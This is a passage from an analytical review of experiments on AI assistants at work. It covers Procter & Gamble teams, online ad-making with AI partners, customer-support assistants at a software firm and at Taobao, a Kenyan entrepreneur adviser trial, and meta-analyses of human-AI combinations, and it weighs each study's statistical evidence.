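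These gains in quality are much smaller than those in Argentina. If scores followed a bell curve, adding a colleague would lift a proposal from the 50th percentile of unassisted individuals' work to about the 60th, and adding AI would lift it to about the 64th.

The best-known result is that one person with AI matched a pair without it. The individuals with AI scored 0.13 SD higher on average, but given the published margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 SD in favour of the pairs to 0.35 SD in favour of the individuals. AI was therefore not much worse than a colleague on this task, and may have been better.

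An AI assistant also used less staff time than a human colleague. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time than individuals without it, and that pairs with AI spent 12.7% less. The published article leaves time out of its main results. Pairs without AI took about as long as individuals without it, so each of their proposals used about twice as much labour. If an individual without AI takes 30 minutes, a pair without AI uses 60 minutes of paid time, and an individual with AI uses about 25, or 42% as much as the pair. This leaves out the hour of training, which people would need only once.

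AI helped pairs less than it helped individuals, if it helped them at all. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 SD higher than pairs without it, but a difference at least that large would appear about 24% of the time if AI had no effect. The researchers compare this with the individuals' gain of 0.37 SD to estimate how much of that gain came from AI replacing a colleague. They attribute about 40% of it (0.15 ÷ 0.37) to help that a pair could also use, and the other 60% to AI doing what a colleague otherwise does. They call this split only indicative, and the 0.15 is so imprecise that the true share for the first part could be anything from none of the gain to all of it.

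AI may also have added little to pairs for a simpler reason. If GPT-4 could write a proposal of a certain standard, and people mostly submitted its text, everyone with AI would end up near that standard, with or without a colleague. In many AI-assisted proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from GPT-4. Even people who submitted only its text had sent it about 24 messages on average, but we don't know whether those exchanges improved the result. The researchers also had GPT-4o answer the same problems alone, but they compared its answers with people's only for similarity, not quality, so the experiment can't show whether people working with AI did better than AI alone.

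Other research on teams has mixed results. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study in which individuals with AI matched human teams, after an adjustment for time spent, but did worse than teams with AI. Teams with several AI assistants did no better than teams with one. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Schmutz and colleagues, who found that adding AI to a team often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

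### Mixing technical and commercial ideas

One reason to work with a colleague is that they know things you don't. To see whether AI could supply this kind of knowledge, the P&G evaluators also marked each proposal on a scale from commercial to technical. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff more market-focused ones. This difference disappeared among those working alone with AI. For example, if P&G wanted more people to try an unfamiliar kind of toothpaste, a chemist might ordinarily suggest changing the formula and a marketer might suggest free samples. With AI, each might propose some of both.

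It is less clear that anyone learned to think like a colleague from another department. AI-assisted proposals were also more similar to one another, so GPT-4 may simply have led everyone to a similar mix of technical and commercial ideas. Without AI, the pairs' proposals tended to be either mostly technical or mostly commercial, perhaps because one member dominated, but this split largely disappeared with AI.

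The researchers also report that AI allowed employees who rarely work on new products to do as well as more experienced pairs. That is true of the average scores, but it doesn't show that AI narrowed the gap between less and more experienced employees. The two groups scored almost the same when working alone without AI. AI raised individuals' scores by 0.32 SD among the less experienced and 0.43 SD among the more experienced.

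### The best proposals

A company that develops only a few of its ideas cares more about the best proposals than about the average one. Pairs with AI seemed to do best by this measure, with 15% of their proposals (roughly 19 of 126) in the top tenth of all submissions, compared with 9 of 154 for individuals without AI. These numbers are small, and the evidence that pairs with AI did better than individuals with AI is fairly weak (p = 0.06). The evidence that they did better than pairs without AI is weaker still (p = 0.19). The researchers also hadn't made this a main question in the plan they registered beforehand.

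A human colleague may be most useful for choosing between ideas. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas that participants started with. But people with AI chose the best of their five ideas to develop only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that a chatbot tends to agree with its user, whereas a colleague might object. People with AI still ended up with better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

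### How people felt

Participants rated their emotions before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more among people with AI than among those without it, and anxiety, frustration and distress fell by about 0.23 standard deviations relative to individuals without AI. Individuals with AI reported at least as large an improvement as pairs without it, so the researchers suggest that AI can provide some of the emotional benefits of a teammate.

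However, participants had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI, so those who could use it straight away had a reason to be pleased, and the others may have been disappointed. Excitement on the first day with a new tool is also a poor guide to how people would feel after a year of working with a chatbot instead of a colleague. Some managers became overconfident with Aristotle, but the AI users in this experiment did not. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely than individuals without AI to expect their proposal to be in the top 10%.

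### What the experiment left out

Evaluators gave AI-assisted proposals higher marks for novelty and business potential, but not for feasibility. The researchers write that the best ideas were good enough to enter P&G's development process, but they couldn't observe what the company did with them, including whether any became a product. They speculate that even a slightly higher chance of finding a successful product could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

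The human colleague in this experiment was also a rather weak comparison for the AI. Individuals without AI typically spent only about 25 minutes on the task, and pairs took about as long. Two strangers on a short call have little time to learn each other's strengths, whereas colleagues who have worked together for years already know them and can warn each other weeks later when a plan starts to go wrong.

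P&G had close links to the research. Four of the eleven authors work there, and the company supported Harvard's HBS AI Institute through gifts to Harvard Business School between 2023 and 2025. Another author, Karim Lakhani, was a paid consultant to P&G in 2021 and 2022. *The Cybernetic Teammate* discloses these links and states that the authors kept full intellectual independence. Blind marking and a preregistered plan also leave little room for a sponsor's interests to bias the main result, though they offer less protection for findings from later exploratory analysis.

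### Making ads with an AI partner

A proposal's value to a business ultimately depends on customers, and a second experiment tested their response. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had people design online ads for a think tank's annual report, then paid to run some of them. The main figures here come from the paper's February 2026 revision.

Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 Americans through Prolific and randomly paired each with another participant or an AI agent. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as they could, each with an image, a headline and some text. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images in the shared workspace, but only the human could submit an ad. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had and instructed the agent to pretend to be human, though some participants guessed.

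The teams made 11,024 ads. A pair of humans made about 7.6 on average, or 3.85 per person, while a person with an AI partner made about 5.8. The AI partner therefore raised output per worker by 50%. Human-AI teams sent 25% more messages about the task and 18% fewer social ones, and their human members made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. Teams that left more of the work to the AI made ads that were more alike.

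Ju and Aral's 50% gain comes from comparing people who worked with an AI to people who worked with a human partner. No one in the experiment worked alone, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI would help someone who does. Two people who must agree on every headline may make fewer ads each than they would separately. At P&G, pairs without AI took about as long on one proposal as individuals without AI did, so the individuals produced about twice as many proposals per person. Some of the 50% may likewise come from removing the human partner, and Ju and Aral acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the AI's contribution.

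The figure was also higher in the March 2025 version of the paper, which gave 60% in the summary and up to 73% in the main text. Reviews written before the revision, including *AI and jobs*, quote the older range. Output per person in the human-AI teams hardly changed between versions, but in the human pairs it rose from 3.2 ads to 3.85. One possible reason is that the revision left out pairs that had lost a member, which would raise the human average and shrink the advantage of having an AI partner. The 2025 version counted 576 human pairs but only 1,052 people in them, 100 fewer than that many full pairs would contain.

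### Testing the ads on X

Ju and Aral first had 1,195 other people rate the ads on a seven-point scale. Ads from human-AI teams scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 points lower for images. The raters said they were about equally likely to click on both kinds.

In January and February 2025, the researchers ran 2,000 of the ads on X (formerly Twitter), where they appeared on users' screens about 5 million times. They divided the ads into 400 campaigns and gave each campaign its own set of postcodes, so that the campaigns wouldn't compete for the same people. Overall, they detected no difference in performance between ads made by two humans and ads made by a human and an AI. Ju and Aral think the better text and the worse images cancelled out.

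The ratings only partly predicted how well the ads did. Ads with higher-rated text got slightly more clicks, and ads with higher-rated images cost less per click. But when people rated how likely they were to click on an ad, their answers predicted neither result. People paid to study an ad may be poor judges of what they would do when scrolling past it.

Chance also limits how well any rating can predict the success of one ad. Each ad appeared about 2,500 times. If one viewer in 200 clicked, an ad would get about 12 clicks, and luck alone could easily make that 9 or 16. X's software also chooses which people in an area see each ad, so an ad could do well because it reached a better audience. Averaging over many ads reduces the effect of chance, but not necessarily the effect of this targeting.

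Most simulated work can't be tested this way because its customers are invented. P&G's proposals could in principle become products sold in shops, but that would take years, the company would develop only a few of them, and their sales would also depend on price and marketing. Ads are unusually easy to test because participants can finish them in minutes, publishing them is fairly cheap, and the platform counts the clicks.

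A market test is valuable because a grader's score depends on what the researchers decide to reward. If Ju and Aral had marked only the text of the ads, the human-AI teams would have won. They would also have won by about 0.1 points on a simple average of text and images, yet neither kind of team did better on X. An AI grader would have been even more misleading, because GPT-4o-mini gave the two groups' images similar marks and rated the human-AI teams' ads as more likely to attract clicks.

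A misleading ad can attract clicks from people who leave at once, so Ju and Aral gave each ad its own link to the think tank's report to track how much of it visitors viewed and for how long. Again, they found no detectable difference between the ads made by two humans and those made by a human and an AI.

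## Assistants in working businesses: customer service and small firms

Ju and Aral showed the ads to real customers, but the people who made the ads were online recruits doing a 40-minute task. Other researchers studied people who used an assistant in their own work for weeks or months. In customer service, staff with an assistant worked faster, and the weaker staff improved the most. Among small businesses in Kenya, a chatbot adviser had no detectable effect on average sales and profits, and seems to have hurt the businesses that were already doing badly.

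### Technical support at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small-business owners in the United States with problems such as payroll errors and trouble logging in. A chat lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

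The company introduced its assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past customer service chats, with labels showing whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by the best agents got extra weight. During a chat, the agent saw links to the company's technical documents and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. If the training data contained too little on a topic, the assistant suggested nothing.

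Agents got the assistant at different times because each new user had to attend a three-hour training session, only two people could lead the sessions, and the budget capped the number of users. Managers decided who went first, rather than a lottery, and they seem to have favoured stronger agents. Before getting the assistant, the agents who received it resolved 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 among those who never got it. With the assistant, they resolved 2.5. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would suggest a 47% improvement, which greatly overstates the assistant's effect.

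Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared the change in each agent's output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. If an agent goes from 2.0 resolved issues an hour to 2.4, while similar agents without the assistant go from 2.0 to 2.1, the estimated effect is 0.3 issues an hour. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences in ability. The researchers also adjusted for experience, because new agents improve quickly anyway. They estimate that the assistant raised output by 0.30 resolved issues an hour, or 15%.

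The estimate would still be too high if managers had picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis using the date when the assistant first reached an agent's team, office or employer, which depends less on a manager's opinion of that agent. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 issues an hour. The company also ran a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, and the results were similar. But the researchers had no record of who was in the pilot's control group, so they compared its treatment group with every agent who lacked the assistant. The evidence for a substantial gain is good, though a full randomised trial would have been more convincing.

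Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and agents handled more of them at the same time. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction didn't change. Agents therefore produced more per hour at about the same quality, which is a productivity gain in the ordinary sense, unlike the higher marks in most of the simulations. Customers also wrote more politely and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often.

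### How the tool spread the habits of strong agents

As in Argentina, the weakest performers gained the most. Agents in the bottom fifth, ranked by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more issues an hour. Those in the top fifth showed no detectable gain in output, solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. New agents also became competent sooner. They reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it.

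Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. Good support agents know things that are hard to write in a manual, such as how many questions to ask before proposing a fix. Suppose a customer reports that the payroll program has crashed. A new agent might tell them to reinstall it, while an experienced one would first ask what they had clicked. If the assistant had learned to suggest that question from experienced agents' chats, the new agent could ask it too. The best agents would gain little, because the suggestions would mostly resemble what they already write.

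The pattern of time savings fits this explanation. The assistant shortened chats on the most common topics by about 10% and chats on moderately rare ones by 14%. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password. But an agent may have seen only a few cases of a rarer problem, such as deducting child support from an employee's wages, while the company's records contain many.

Weak and strong agents with the assistant also began to write more alike. The similarity in meaning between their chats, which the researchers measured with software on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.55 to 0.61. The weak agents' writing changed the most. This evidence is limited because similarity would also rise if weak agents were just pasting in the suggestions. The researchers call it only suggestive, since the topics of the chats may have changed too.

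The best evidence that agents learned something comes from software failures. When the assistant stopped working for a few minutes or hours, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was larger for agents who had used it longer, and appeared only among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

The size of this carry-over is uncertain. Compared with chats before agents had the assistant, chats were about 15% to 25% shorter during failures and 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. Agents are unlikely to have done better without it, so part of the difference is probably noise, or the failures may have coincided with easier chats. Still, it makes sense that support agents would learn more than the participants in Argentina. After getting the assistant, the agents handled more than 700 chats each on average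 and could see how customers reacted to its suggestions, whereas the Argentine participants wrote one email and never got a reply.

Agents followed about 38% of the suggestions. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month still gained about 10% in output, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%, though agents chose how much to rely on the assistant. The best agents followed more of its suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work had fallen slightly. This could become a problem because the company trains new versions of the assistant on those agents' chats. If they stop working out their own answers, the company will have fewer good new ones to train it on. The researchers found no sign of this during the study.

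### A randomised trial at Alibaba

A larger randomised trial avoids the problem of managers choosing who gets the assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place at Taobao, a shopping website owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Two of the paper's six authors work at Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen customer service agents and left 3,045 without it. All had been in the job for less than a year.

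The agents dealt with refunds, returns, exchanges and similar problems that Taobao's customer chatbot had failed to solve. Chats averaged just under 8 minutes, and agents usually had two or three open at once. The assistant, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step, such as speeding up an exchange. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. They used the suggestions in only about 22% of chats.

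| Outcome | Average level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returned with the same problem within three days | 38% | None detected | None detected |

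The last column gives the estimated effects of an agent going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them. These effects are roughly four times the effects of access, because access raised use by only about 25 percentage points.

These gains are much smaller than those at the software company. Access to the assistant saved about 5 seconds per chat. One reason the saving was so small is that the assistant mainly helped at the start, when the agent was identifying the problem, which took only about 36 seconds. Halving that time would shorten the whole chat by 4%. Much of the rest of the chat can be spent contacting the seller or getting a solution approved.

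Customers rated the service slightly higher, but just as many came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determine what agents can offer, and the assistant didn't change those rules. A customer who isn't entitled to a refund might get a quicker and clearer refusal, rate the service higher, and still come back to ask again. A company that looked only at ratings would therefore overestimate how much the assistant had helped.

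The researchers also divided the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Share of chats using the assistant | Effect of access on rating | Effect of access on chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | −5.7% |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.19 | None detected |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.08 | −2.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | None detected | None detected |
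| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | None detected |

The estimated effects on the best and weakest agents' ratings look too large. Ni and colleagues' figures imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the weakest agents' average rating by 2.1 points, from 2.2 to 4.3. That would put them above the best agents, who averaged 4.0 before the trial. Suggesting a diagnosis and next step is unlikely to raise ratings that much.

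Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation, and it may also have exaggerated the levelling in the shoe-design task. Agents had only about 37 ratings each from before the trial, so some were in the bottom fifth partly through bad luck and would have recovered without help. Comparing agents in the same fifth with and without the assistant should remove this problem, because both groups would recover equally. But the estimated gain for the bottom fifth, 0.81 points, is almost identical to the raw rise of 0.80 among its agents who got the assistant. Either the bottom fifth of the control group didn't recover at all, which would be surprising, or the calculation didn't fully subtract their recovery. The published results list adjustments for each agent and each day, but none for how each fifth changes over time.

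This problem doesn't affect the trial's overall averages, but it makes it hard to tell how much the assistant narrowed the gap between agents, or whether it really made the best ones worse. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routine of switching between chats. When these agents used it, they took about 9% longer to reply to customers, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Their explanation is plausible, and the best agents at the software company also did slightly worse on quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean and found that output rose among strong, middling and weak agents alike, so their evidence of a narrowing gap is more reliable.

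### Advice for Kenyan business owners

Unlike a support agent, who is brought problems by customers, the owner of a small business has to decide which problems to work on. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial in Kenya that tested whether an AI adviser could help. They used Facebook ads to recruit 640 people who ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Profits averaged about 20,000 shillings (roughly US$120) a month.

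The 322 owners in the treatment group could message an AI adviser on WhatsApp, Kenya's main messaging app. The adviser ran on GPT-4, with instructions to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to hear more about one of them. A coffee seller, for example, asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who don't pay.

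The 318 owners in the control group got links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization. People seldom read such guides, so the links served as a placebo. They made it less likely that owners with the adviser would report better results just because the researchers had paid them attention.

The study ran for more than five months, from May to November 2023, but owners had the adviser for only about the last two and a half. The researchers surveyed everyone three times beforehand and four times afterwards, and combined the businesses' weekly and monthly revenue and profits into one index of performance. The owners reported these figures themselves and may have made errors. But 97% of them completed all four later surveys, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the results.

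| Owners | Effect of access on performance | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to +0.16 SD | None detected |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 SD | −8% |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 SD | +15% |

The average effect was close to zero, but the trial can't rule out a useful gain. Profits vary so much between these businesses that the standard deviation (SD) of monthly profit in the control group was a little larger than the average. A rise of 0.16 SD would be worth roughly 17% of that average, so the true average effect could be a small loss or a gain as large as the software company's 15%.

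### How firm is the split?

A split like this can arise by chance, but Otis and colleagues reduced that risk by registering their plan before they knew the adviser's effects. They planned to split the owners by earlier performance, gender and use of ChatGPT, and only earlier performance made a detectable difference.

In the online appendix to the published article, Otis and colleagues also correct the results for the number of tests. The corrected p-values are 0.02 for the weaker owners' loss, 0.09 for the stronger owners' gain and 0.02 for the difference between them. The evidence that the adviser hurt weaker businesses is therefore better than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. Accordingly, the published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10% but says that the stronger ones "may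 have benefited" by over 15%. Some of the same researchers drop this caution in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and write that AI boosted the stronger group's revenues and profits by 15%.

The results also depend somewhat on how the researchers treat very large and very small businesses. They were weakest after a transformation that shrinks the differences between large values. Otis and colleagues argue that this transformation is unsuitable because it exaggerates differences between businesses that earn almost nothing. The objection is reasonable, but a result that depends on such choices needs to be repeated with other business owners.

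It is also unclear how many owners in the control group were using AI on their own. According to the appendix, 38% of them used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, but the MIT Sloan article says 80% of participants had never used it or any other generative AI tool. If the appendix is right, the trial partly compared a specially designed adviser with ordinary ChatGPT, and may understate the effect of having any AI at all.

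### What owners did with the advice

Otis and colleagues found no sign that the split arose because weaker owners asked worse questions. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. The researchers trained a computer model to guess whether an owner belonged to the weaker or the stronger half, and it did no better than chance from either the owners' messages or the adviser's answers.

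In describing what they had changed, about 53% of the weaker owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of the weaker owners without it. Stronger owners with the adviser were more likely to describe changes that suited their particular business. One started renting out gaming accessories at an internet café, a car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers, and another owner found a way to get power during blackouts.

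Discounts can easily reduce profits. Suppose a shop buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells 100 bars a week at 100 shillings each, earning a profit of 2,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price to 90, the profit on each bar falls from 20 shillings to 10, and the shop has to sell twice as many bars to earn the same amount. A shop with a bigger margin, or with competitors whose customers it could win, might do better from the same cut.

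However, 55% of the stronger owners in the control group mentioned discounts and advertising, compared with 41% of the weaker ones, so these aren't signs of a badly run business. The adviser seems to have moved weaker owners towards what stronger owners were already doing. These tactics may have suited the stronger businesses but not the weaker ones, or the losses may have had another cause. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because owners weren't randomly assigned to follow particular suggestions.

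In a February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks, but they now emphasise owners' judgement. "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School. That may be right, but the trial divided owners by revenue and profits and didn't measure their judgement. Stronger businesses also tend to have more cash. An owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out, so some weaker owners may have recognised the better ideas but been unable to afford them.

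### Why support agents and business owners fared differently

In a support chat, the customer raises the problem, and an experienced agent has often solved it before. The software company's assistant was trained on chats that recorded what worked. The Kenyan adviser had only what the owner typed to work from, with no records of which changes had raised profits at similar businesses nearby. It also offered several suggestions whenever an owner asked a business question, whereas the software company's assistant made no suggestion when it had too little information.

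Mistakes also do less harm in a support chat and are easier to correct. If a suggested fix doesn't work, the customer usually reports this within minutes, and the agent tries another. An owner who cuts prices may need weeks to find out whether it worked, and even then a fall in profits could be due to a new competitor or a slow month. The owner also bears any loss personally, while an agent who sends a bad reply mostly wastes a little of the employer's time. Agents do similar tasks hundreds of times, so they can learn which suggestions to trust, but an owner might change prices only once or twice in the whole trial.

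Otis and colleagues suggest that the quality of the assistant's advice varies more when the problem is open-ended. On a narrow task, most suggestions may be good, so it matters little which one is picked. On an open-ended problem, an owner might get ten suggestions, of which three would raise profits by 10%, three would lower them by 10% and four would do nothing. An owner who picks one at random gains nothing on average. One who can recognise the good suggestions gains 10%, while one who is drawn to the bad ones, perhaps because they are the easiest to carry out, loses 10%.

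Simulated tasks are usually much closer to support chats than to running a business. In the Argentine experiment, the boss had already noticed that the North branch was slow and decided it was worth fixing. The report contained the cause, and the participant didn't have to pay for the solution. A real restaurant owner might first have to work out whether the main problem was slow deliveries, high rent or an unpopular menu. The Argentine result is therefore better evidence about help desks than about how a chatbot's advice would affect a struggling restaurant.

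This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies used different AI models in different countries and measured different outcomes. The customer service research measured issues resolved, which can rise without the company earning more, while the Kenyan trial measured the earnings of whole businesses. A better test would give similar owners either an open-ended adviser or help with narrow tasks, such as writing an ad or checking their accounts, and compare their profits.

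In the MIT Sloan article, the researchers suggest improving the adviser by giving it an owner's financial records, so that it could detect when a shop's margins were too thin for a discount. Holtz also mentions some evidence that adding human coaches helps. The Kenyan trial tested neither change. Holtz estimates that the adviser costs only a few dollars per owner once built, so even a fairly small benefit could justify using it.

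## What the experiments together say about the source of the gains

The software company's support agents became 15% more productive with an assistant that ran on GPT-3. Kenyan business owners had the much stronger GPT-4, but it made no detectable difference to their average results, so a better model alone doesn't guarantee a gain. The table compares the main experiments.

| Participants and task | Model | Compared with | Main result | AI tested alone? |
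|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine adults answering a boss's email | GPT-4.1 | No assistant | Quality +1.24 SD (less education), +0.83 SD (more education) | No |
| Professionals writing business documents | GPT-3.5 | No assistant | Quality +0.45 SD, time −40% | Yes: people using it scored no higher |
| Industrial firm's staff doing three office tasks | Generative AI, 2025 or earlier | No assistant | Faster on all three; worse at finding facts, better at summaries and ideas | No |
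| Consultants planning a shoe launch | GPT-4 | No assistant | Marks +32%, about 25% faster | No |
| Consultants choosing a brand to invest in | GPT-4 | No assistant | Correct choices −19 points | Only while designing the case |
| Managers revising a startup plan | GPT-4o | Revising alone | Quality +0.26 on a five-point scale | No |
| Procter & Gamble staff developing a product | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Working alone without AI | Quality +0.37 SD, time −16% | For similarity, not quality |
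| Online recruits making ads | GPT-4o | A human partner | Ads per person +50%, no detectable difference on X | No |
| Software company's support agents | GPT-3 | Agents without it | Issues resolved per hour +15% | No |
| Taobao's support agents | Qwen | Agents without it | Chats 1.1% shorter, ratings +0.04 | No |
| Kenyan business owners | GPT-4 | Links to business guides | No detectable average change | No |

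We can't use the table to rank the assistants because the results are in different units. A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that only Noy and Zhang, in the writing experiment, scored the AI's own answers for quality alongside people's. They found that people added nothing on average. To learn whether that is typical, we have to look at a much larger set of experiments.

### People with AI against AI alone

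The automated review that Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026 pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 in Hedges' g, a standardised effect size. But in the 171 comparisons that included a score for the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

Hedges' g measures a gain in standard deviations, with a small correction because small samples slightly exaggerate effects. With 20 people in each group, the correction turns a gain of 0.50 into 0.49. For outcomes such as time or errors, where lower is better, the researchers reverse the sign. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 lifts an average performer to about the 70th percentile of people working alone, and a g of −0.35 puts the average human-AI pair at about the 36th percentile of the stronger party's solo scores.

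Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with help from an image-recognition system. The system was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy, and they took longer. They often gave its advice too little weight, and most cases would have gone better if either the radiologist or the system had decided alone.

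Part of the 0.35 shortfall may come from the method. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good, and an experiment has 30 scores for each. One average will be higher by luck, and the method compares the pair with that higher average. This would produce an apparent shortfall of about 0.1 even if the pair were as good as each of them alone. This bias can't easily explain all of the 0.35, because it is smaller when one party is clearly better or the experiment is larger.

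The result also agrees with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same three researchers. It pooled 370 effect sizes, mostly from older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than write. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. The two reviews have almost no experiments in common.

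### When people and AI work well together

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. The best predictor of whether AI helped people was which did better alone. People gained a lot from AI when it did better alone than they did, but not when they did better. The AI's advantage was concentrated in tasks that required a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis. People and AI did about equally well alone on tasks that required creating something.

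Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. For example, a manager might work out why a branch is slow and leave the AI to draft the email. Compared with working alone, people gained more from the AI when it explained its answers.

People recruited through online task marketplaces gained less than other participants, which slightly weakens the suspicion that online experiments exaggerate the benefits of AI.

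These patterns are only suggestive. The researchers tested each feature separately and didn't adjust for the number of tests, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. The features also overlap. If experiments with a division of labour tend to use better assistants, for instance, the better assistants might explain the gains.

### How far to trust the pooled figures

Results vary widely around the averages. About 93% of this variation reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is sampling error. An employer can't assume that a new assistant will produce a gain of 0.53 on a particular task, because the true effect could easily be zero or twice as large.

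The review includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, which excludes working papers like the one in which Cruces and colleagues released the Argentine results. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for filling in missing studies added none, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle whether such studies are missing.

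The shortfall is estimated from only 54 experiments. When the researchers excluded the eight most unusual, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but was still clear. Excluding outliers from the full set of 451 experiments reduced the gain over people alone much less, from 0.53 to 0.45.

AI agents did nearly all of the review. OpenAI models screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and had a model from Anthropic check another 30. The Anthropic model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but up to about one paper in ten could still contain them.

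In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled a smaller set of studies closer to ordinary work and expressed the gains as percentages. They found 45 papers, and 41 gave usable percentages. The simple average of the 1,161 estimates was 26%, but the median was 15%. After giving more weight to precise estimates and allowing for the similarity of estimates from the same paper, they estimated an average gain of 16.7%.

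They then tried to correct for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. Suppose many teams run small studies of an assistant that really saves 5% of people's time. By chance, some will measure a 20% saving and others a loss. If only the teams that measure large savings publish, the published small studies will show much larger gains than the big ones. Coupé and Wu saw a pattern like this, so they estimated what a perfectly precise study would find.

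The estimated average gain depends on how the bias grows as studies become less precise. If it grows in proportion to a study's standard error (a measure of its imprecision), the average gain falls to 7.4%. If it grows with the square of the standard error, so that it mainly affects the least precise studies, the gain returns to 16.7%. Coupé and Wu prefer the second figure, which follows the usual procedure in this kind of analysis. But the first assumption fits their data better by the measure they use to choose between other models, so the 7.4% deserves more weight than they give it, and their headline 17% is less certain than it sounds.

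That productivity average combines measures of quantity, such as time taken or items produced, with measures of quality. The estimated gain was 22.5% for quantity and 8% for quality, though the difference could be due to chance.

### What produces the gain

The AI's own ability explains the results better than anything else. On tasks that the AI did well, people often submitted its text with few changes and got good marks. On the investment case, which the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4, using it made people's performance worse. This fits the pooled finding that people gain most when the AI is better at the task than they are.

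In the Argentine experiment, users mostly asked the assistant for answers. They asked it to check their own answer for fewer than 3% of the parts of the task, according to the March 2026 version of the paper by Cruces and colleagues.

The investment case also shows that people can contribute. Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand, so as a group they may well have done better than GPT-4 would have alone, though they did worse than colleagues who worked without it.

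Faster drafting is a benefit, but it mostly explains the time saved rather than the rise in quality. Noy and Zhang's participants did not score higher when they kept working after pasting in a draft, as they should have if quality had improved because quick drafts left more time for thought. In Argentina, quality rose a great deal although the assistant saved only about a minute, and the share of people who called the task easy or very easy rose by just 7 percentage points.

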